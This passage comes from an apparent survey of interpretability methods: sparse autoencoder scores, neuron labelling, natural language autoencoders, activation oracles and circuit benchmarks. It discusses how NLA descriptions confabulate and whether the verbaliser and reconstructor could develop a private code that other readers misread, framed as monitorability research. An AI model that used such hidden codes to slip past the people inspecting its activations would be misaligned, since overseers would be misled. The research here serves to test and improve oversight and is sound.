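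Even if an explanation accurately predicts when a feature fires, it still needs to be tested by intervening on the feature. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that high-scoring explanations of neurons did not reliably predict the effects of intervening on those neurons.

### Choosing which features to edit

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones fire when the behaviour occurs, and then steer or ablate the best candidates. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why this can fail. An internal number can match the output on every input without having any effect on it, as in the tiny network that Makelov and colleagues built. Because the two never differ in ordinary runs, no score computed only from activations and outputs in those runs can show whether the number affects the output. This includes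 detection scores.

Guo and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. They compared two ways of predicting what an edit does to the probability of the answer. One was a probe that fits a straight line between a feature's strength and the answer's log-probability across prompts. The other used the gradient, which a single backward pass through the model supplies and which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation:

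predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

They then ablated features one at a time. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent.

The probe did worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token position. Many features fired only at earlier positions, so the probe often predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but they still overestimated the effects of edits.

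The choice of score also affects which features researchers would pick. The feature ranked first by the gradient had the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for a statistical importance score and 1 for the size of the probe's coefficient. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the highest importance score barely changed this. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

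Gradients describe small changes, so they predict the effects of strong steering less accurately. Their predictions were still useful when the steering was as strong as the feature's highest natural activation. At five times that strength, they were off by more than half for most features, and the only way to find out what such an edit does is to run the model with it.

### High scores for a network that has learned nothing

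The random-weights test that some saliency maps failed also reveals a weakness in description scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing.

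In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, but the test separated them better in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance in a control where fresh random noise replaced every occurrence of a word in the trained model's input, so the test does not give everything a high score.

A random network can score well because it treats the same word in much the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "contract" and hardly anything else. The description "the word 'contract'" is then correct, and a judge can easily use it to predict when the feature fires. The score does not show that the network learned the feature in training. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks were tied to fewer distinct tokens than those in trained networks. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers only in the trained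 models.

Heap and colleagues partly defend SAEs. A random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that computation faithfully. Similar average scores also don't imply similar features, since a feature for irony and a feature for one word can be equally predictable. Earlier comparisons found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models that play chess. So the results show that the average score doesn't prove learning, but they don't show that the features of trained models are trivial.

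### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. They trained three handicapped versions:

- The decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values.
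- The encoder's weights stayed random, and training could change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- The decoder's directions could move, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting positions.

They report these scores for the handicapped and fully trained versions:

| Test | Handicapped | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations (1 is exact) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Predicting firing from descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
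| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most troubling, because edits are supposed to be a harder test than predicting when a feature fires. It suggests that an edit can succeed with features that are not the model's own units of computation, much as steering along a direction can control a model that never uses that direction on its own.

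However, none of the handicapped versions was fully random. An SAE with random directions can still learn when each feature should fire. Directions limited to 37 degrees of movement can also change considerably, since up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the starting direction (1 − 0.8², where 0.8 is the required cosine similarity). In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so that much tilt could make a real difference. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn mostly by making small adjustments to their random starting directions. If so, the handicapped SAEs score well because they have learned something too, but the scores still wouldn't measure how much.

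Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover real features by using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by combining about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, explaining about 67 per cent of the variance, but recovered almost none of the true directions, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the ones that appeared most often.

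TopK succeeded when the fixed number of features it keeps matched the 20 directions that were active on average. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when it kept 50 features instead of 20. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model. Heap and colleagues found high description scores on random networks in their main experiments, which used TopK, so this design does not prevent such scores.

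### One label for many features

A description can predict a feature's firing well and still fit many other features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had labelled 101 features "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label still leaves as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

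The notes beside the labels include some of the details that the labels left out. Among the features labelled "plural nouns", some fired in algebra, others in scientific writing or in several languages, and some predicted words such as "are" and "were".

The 82 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to a whole dictionary. The most common labels mostly concern grammatical number, so the collection contains unusually many similar features. It also mixes two models and many layers, and a model can be expected to represent plural nouns in more than one layer. Features at the same site are clearer cases. Ten features at one site all had the label "she", and nine at another had the label "promotes plural verb forms". These labels may all be accurate, but a reader can't learn from them how the features in each group differ.

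Detection scores do not penalise this. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same description, they get the same score. McCann proposes a score that requires a description to distinguish a feature from its neighbours:

1. Find the features that fire on the most similar texts.
2. For each neighbour, collect texts on which only the original feature fires and texts on which only the neighbour fires.
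3. Ask a judge, using the original feature's description, which text in each pair should make it fire.

A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection, and McCann has not yet run it. Another proposal, which needs less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. If 101 features share the label "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would fall to less than 0.01, which seems too harsh for a description that may be true of all of them.

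When several features fit the same label, how much that matters depends on how people use the label. Someone looking for texts about plural nouns may not care which feature fired. But the claim "the model uses the plural-noun feature to choose the verb" is ambiguous until the author says which feature, and ablating one feature tests the claim only for that feature.

### Different dictionaries, different features

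Even a precise description applies to a feature of one particular SAE. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data but from different random starting values learned different features. In one pair of large SAEs for Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of features were shared.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. In 2025, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some could replace a feature the smaller SAE already had, while others improved its reconstruction when added, so they contained information it had missed. Many features of larger SAEs could also be broken down into combinations of more general ones, which is evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE finds the model's basic units.

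Finding no feature for deception in one SAE is weak evidence that the model has no representation of deception, because another SAE might have such a feature or might divide the concept among several.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that features don't have to be unique to be useful. We can test whether a feature fires on legal text even if another SAE would not contain that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a reusable set of features can help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, which a probe trained for one known concept cannot do. These are good reasons to use SAEs to find hypotheses, but they don't support claims about which concepts a model has, because those claims depend on the SAE's dictionary.

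### Do single neurons have one job?

Neurons are part of the model, so they avoid the problem of competing dictionaries. Researchers had largely given up on labelling them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. The 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the models, tools and criteria all differ.

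The percentage depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay treats these additions as natural extensions of the original job. Running the finished model can show that the neuron fires on all three, but not whether detecting them is one job. Following the neuron through training provides evidence about that, though a critic could still call the result two jobs. The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts. Cammarata acknowledges both choices and offers the figure only as a rough guide.

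Looking at outputs can also change how many separate things a neuron seems to respond to. One neuron seemed to respond to the Titanic and to various unrelated texts, but in many of the unrelated texts the next word was "boat". The tool had analyzed only the text before that word, so it didn't detect what those cases had in common.

More specific tests came in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. For each run, they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons in those blocks, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

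- A judge used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description. Using the simulated values undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A model used the description to write new texts, some of which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

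The 95 per cent figure has the same weakness as the 90 per cent figure for "legal text", because random passages are easy to rule out. The simulation is a harder test because the description has to provide values that the rest of the model can use. Writing new texts is also a good test, because a wrong description would give little help in writing one that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. But a text can succeed by matching the neuron's main function, so this test reveals little about any others.

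*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the ablation test to 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore involve more neurons in a larger model, even if every neuron had a clear description. The reply does not test the 90 per cent estimate, but inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to do so.

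Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the model's calculation. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute one concept in legal texts and a different one in recipes without contributing both at once.

Researchers tested their written descriptions of neurons by switching the neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a single neuron with a clear meaning seldom fully explains an answer.

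In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what made them fire and what they contributed to the output, then tested them for detecting harmful text and for steering the model. As detectors, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

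## Free-text readings of a model's activations

A label such as "legal text" describes one feature or neuron, but an activation combines many of them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text.

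Nobody can look up what an activation means, so in training Anthropic counts a description as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Some claims in these descriptions are about the input text, and a reader can check them against it. Others are about what the model is doing, such as planning a rhyme, and a successful rebuild is much weaker evidence for those.

### Training an NLA

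An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of one token's usual vector, and writes a description. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple fitted formula turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

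Training begins with a warm start, because a copy that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and summarises what a language model must be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to write each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary. Claude sees only the snippet, so its summaries are guesses about the model's internal state.

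Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and earns more reward the closer the reconstructor's guess comes to the original. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to guess better from those descriptions. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, both parts are trying to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, after scaling every activation to length 1. A separate penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its warm-start style, since the loss does not require readable text.

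Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Exact reconstruction scores 1, and guessing h̄ every time scores 0. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

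The descriptions also became more informative as the FVE rose. A grader that saw only the descriptions correctly answered more questions about the underlying text and the model's behaviour, although some gains were small. For the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them unprompted. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In some, a system prompt told an assistant to adopt a certain personality, and the oracle had to describe the assistant's tone from the activations. Other examples asked whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after the text that produced the activations.

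An oracle's training therefore penalises false answers, unlike an NLA's. But researchers have no answer key for questions such as whether a model suspects it is being tested, so an oracle can only generalise to them from questions like those about tone and film reviews. Oracles have recovered some facts that researchers had hidden in models, but they often guess wrong. They also answer even when they have little evidence, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

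An oracle can also give a correct answer that anyone could have reached by reading the input. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text.

The wording of a question can affect the answer too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained NLAs as oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by up to 10 per cent. They prefer NLAs when they don't yet know what to ask. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the question itself might have prompted a yes.

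### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs often confabulate, meaning they produce fluent but false text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The input said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly mentioned someone's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

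Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the input. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about broad themes, but only 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading NLA output for repeated themes and checking conclusions by other methods.

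Lek and colleagues examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were contradicted by the input or had no support in it. These figures probably overstate how many of the claims are false, because a correct claim about the model's processing or about what it will write next may also have no support in the input. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

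The effect of training on confabulation is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat during training in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues used the same method to train NLAs for three open models, and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both became more common as reconstruction improved.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that confabulation should be expected, because reconstruction rewards a description for picking out an activation, whether or not it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine a description in which a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part is an identifying clause, which picks out the state, and the second is a characterising clause, which describes what the state does.

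If the identifying clause already contains all the information the reconstructor uses, deleting the characterising clause won't change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation. If they don't, the true and false descriptions score the same.

The Dallas prompt is another example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only "Texas" from each phrase, the two would score equally. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this example is idealised, since a real activation contains more than Texas and a reconstructor would not rebuild it identically from the two phrases.

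They also accept that characterising clauses can affect the reconstruction. A phrase about softening bad news may well help to rebuild the activation, but a false phrase could help just as much if the verbaliser used it consistently. For example, if it wrote "estimating the reader's social class" for these activations and no others, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild them from that phrase. The loss only compares the original activation with the reconstructed one, so it doesn't test whether the description matches the model's behaviour.

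This argument is sound about what the training objective requires, but it does not show that truth makes no difference in real NLAs. Both parts start as language models that already use English words with their ordinary meanings, and a true statement is often an easy way to convey information. How much reconstruction favours true statements in practice has to be measured.

### Deleting and changing claims

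Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which suggests that good reconstruction depends to some extent on the claims being true. But the difference was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any characterising clauses.

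Among the false claims, deleting those related to the input hurt the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the input's content. For a text about Korean history, naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still points to roughly the right activation. Because true claims are on average the closest of all, the deletion experiment can't show whether the reconstructor responds to truth or to closeness.

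A better test changes whether a claim is true while keeping the wording almost the same. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) ran this test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. One edit changed "trademark" to "copyright" in the description of a conversation about trademark compliance. The reconstructor then rebuilt an activation from each version, and the version whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one was chosen.

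The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. They won only 60 per cent of comparisons with versions that had one changed claim (95 per cent confidence interval: 47 to 73 per cent), which is compatible with guessing. Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false description that keeps the NLA's wording could therefore score better than a true one in different words.

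This experiment may understate the reconstructor's sensitivity to truth. Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions were true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of claims from the released NLA for this model lacked support or were contradicted. So some comparisons may have been between two false claims, and a 50 per cent success rate on those would not be a failure. The test also covers only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation.

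In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) also used descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and changed 1,517 specific claims in them one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test often missed a topic the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing barely affected the reconstruction, but masking the content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score mostly reflects the general subject of the text.

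Other evidence suggests that specific details matter more in combination. When a researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an NLA's descriptions for Qwen3.6-27B, the FVE fell by 0.22. Changing the topics and styles instead lowered it by 0.07. About 90 per cent of the original details had no support in the input, so the reconstructor was relying heavily on details that were mostly false. Each detail may contribute too little for a test like Dingeto's to detect, even if together they contribute a lot.

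### An NLA that starts with false descriptions

If training for reconstruction strongly favoured truth, an NLA that started with false descriptions should learn to write true ones. In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one that started with deliberately false descriptions of each snippet, written by Claude.

| | Usual start | False start |
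|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that another model judged the claim to be true of the input text. The NLA that started with false summaries came to reconstruct activations nearly as well as the usual NLA, but almost all of its claims were still false. The usual NLA also became less accurate as its reconstruction improved, but it remained about ten times as accurate as the one that started with false summaries. Much of an NLA's accuracy therefore seems to come from the summaries it starts with.

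In another version, Claude ended every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 12 per cent of training. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout the descriptions, mentions of it fell to 0.6 per cent within 200 of the 780 training steps. This is some reassurance that an NLA won't simply repeat the opinions in its warm start. But a sentence that appears in every description uses up limited space and doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. A false claim that varies with the input can help, so training puts much less pressure on the NLA to drop it.

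The false descriptions contained some true information. Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and its inventions often stayed near the subject. This could explain much of the high FVE, since an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached 0.67. The experiment shows that a mostly false description can score well, but it may not show that an activation can be rebuilt from an entirely false one.

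The researchers also used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup for that model. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, even though its FVE was only 0.61. Accuracy may improve with larger models, but FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more accurate.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that other readers would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training.

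Denamganaï found much the same with paraphrases by a model that hadn't trained with the NLA. The typical paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1 per cent as far as swapping in a description of a different conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15 per cent as far. About one paraphrase in twenty moved it considerably further than the typical one, for no reason apparent from the text. The paraphrasing model was closely related to the verbaliser, so the two may word things similarly.

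These results are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but a code could also consist of false claims. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor has learned to interpret "mirror" as "lamp". A French translation will still mention a mirror, so translating the text does not remove the code.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small synthetic tests, where every input filled the blanks in a fixed template and the true content was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. To check whether this was a private convention, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's descriptions. With this reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their influence.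 The tests on the released NLA did not find such a code. Dingeto attributes the NLA's weak dependence on specific claims mainly to details that the activation doesn't contain.

### Attempts to reward accuracy

One remedy is to reward true claims. The researcher who worked on Qwen3.6-27B added a reward term for the share of a description's specifics, such as names and numbers, that also appear in the input. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42. The NLA could therefore become more accurate without getting worse at reconstruction. But the term only counts exact matches. A description can name the right people and still be wrong about what they did, and a claim about the model's reasoning has nothing in the input to match.

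Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

It worked better to train the model under study so that chosen facts stayed easy to read from its activations. In the synthetic tests, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, they were correct 44 to 46 per cent of the time, and almost never without the extra training. However, researchers have to choose the facts in advance, and the method changes the model they want to explain.

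Lek and colleagues kept reconstruction as the goal but changed the reconstructor's task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and is correctly described as horizontal. This description rules out half the possibilities but doesn't improve the best single guess. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the average is also 2.

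Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" now helps a great deal. These are the shares of claims that the input contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
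| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. But Flow-NLA still has no reward for truth, and most of its claims still lack support.

### Using descriptions to predict behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions help an observer predict the effects of prompt edits taken from their automated investigations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated how likely the edit was to change a particular behaviour. In some trials, it could also request NLA descriptions for up to 32 tokens at a time. The researchers had already run the edited prompts, so they knew each edit's actual effect.

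The NLA descriptions did not improve the predictions for either model, and neither did activation oracles or SAE features. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour in question, but they stated that the first caused the second in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. For instance, a description might mention a function's parameter names and the model's mistake without saying that the names caused the mistake.

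This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the missing statements are characterising clauses. It does not test whether such clauses are true when they appear. Opus could also read the whole conversation without an NLA. Nobody knows how well any method could predict these results without running the edited prompts.

### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor lets researchers test a description on the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit and suggested that the verse was leading up to one.

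The researchers edited this description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a steering direction:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break, at a chosen strength α:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

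At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the ending in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning.

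The steering result is evidence that the activation at the line break can influence a word several tokens later, but it is weaker evidence that the model was planning a rhyme. "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the edit may only have made the model more likely to mention a mouse, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often, although the edit had not inserted any odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the model's internal state and its choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions could have the same effect.

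They propose checking characterising clauses with the same procedure. A researcher would edit only that clause, then rebuild the activation from both the original and the edited text. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two activations and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

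The first step needs a threshold for the size of the difference, because the steering formula scales up even very small ones. In Denamganaï's experiments, changing one token moved the rebuilt activation by only 1.6 degrees, a distance of about 0.03 for vectors of length 1. Steering at a strength of 0.5 would magnify that difference roughly 18 times. The reconstructor's guesses were about 22 degrees away from the real activations, so much of what the formula magnifies could be error. Steering with differences produced by editing irrelevant clauses, scaled to the same length, would show how much of the effect comes from the procedure itself.

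The prediction also has to distinguish the characterising clause from the identifying one. To test "the model is deciding to soften bad news", a researcher could change "soften bad news" to "state bad news bluntly" and count how often the steered model writes "sorry". A drop would be weak evidence, because the edit might only have made apologetic words less likely. A better prediction is that the steered model will put the bad news nearer the start of its reply, even when the prompt tells it not to apologise.

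## Tests on models whose hidden facts are known

Steering can show that editing a model's internal state changes how it delivers bad news, but no known run can show whether that state was a decision to soften the news. When running the model can't test a claim, researchers can instead test the method that produced it. They apply the method to models whose hidden facts they already know, count how often it is right, and use that record to decide how far to trust it elsewhere.

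Researchers have known answers to test against when they build a network to follow a chosen algorithm, train a secret into a model, or ask a question they can answer by running the model.

### Networks built to follow an algorithm

The program Tracr translates a short algorithm directly into a transformer's weights. The resulting network follows the algorithm by construction but looks little like a trained network, since most of its weights and activations are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to follow the same kind of algorithm.

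InterpBench assigned each step of an algorithm to a component of a new network. During training, it made the same interchange intervention in the algorithm and the network, and penalised the network when their answers differed. This penalty alone left the unassigned components free to influence the output, so InterpBench added a second penalty for any change in the output when an unassigned component received its activation from another input. The 16 networks in the main experiment passed both kinds of test every time on validation data. The full benchmark has 86 networks, one of which follows a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary and John task.

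Gupta and colleagues then measured how reliably several methods ranked connections inside the known circuit above connections outside it. ACDC and a version of edge attribution patching that averages several gradients did best, with no significant difference between them. Plain edge attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat an older method, though the two had looked about equally good in comparisons based on circuits people had found by hand.

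Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks won't give faithful results in the largest models. But plain edge attribution patching may have failed because it depends on gradients, and training the networks to perfect scores seems to have left very small gradients. The method nearly matched the best competition entries on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) checked several methods against the 15 attention heads that researchers had identified by hand for the Mary and John task. ACDC found 2 of the 15, plain edge attribution patching found 9, and a variant of it found 10. The comparison covered whole heads rather than connections, and the hand-made circuit may be wrong. The variant's circuit scored only 0.22 when everything outside it was set to zero, while the plain version's circuit scored 0.88.

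Researchers cannot settle such disagreements by comparing their answers with a known correct circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Even training a network to contain a known circuit is difficult. When the same study applied the InterpBench training method to 30 more algorithms, only 8 of the networks passed its checks.

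### When the worse circuit scores higher

Built networks can also reveal faults in the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from ten InterpBench circuits and four published circuits in pretrained language models. They made alternative circuits of equal size by swapping some of each circuit's components for others. They then measured every circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts and its accuracy on another, where the right answer in most tasks was the full model's answer. They counted a misranking when the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was less accurate.

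The scores depended heavily on what replaced the activations outside the circuit. In one built network, altered circuits scored higher than the known circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons when the replacements were zeros, but in 1 per cent when they were activations from other prompts. Where altered circuits scored higher with zeros, their answers matched the model's less often than the known circuit's did, by an average of 61 percentage points.

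Misrankings also occurred among circuits that search methods had found. These are the rates for pairs found by the same method:

| Replacement | Built networks | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 9% | 18% |
| Average activations | 12% | 28% |
| Zeros | 29% | 41% |

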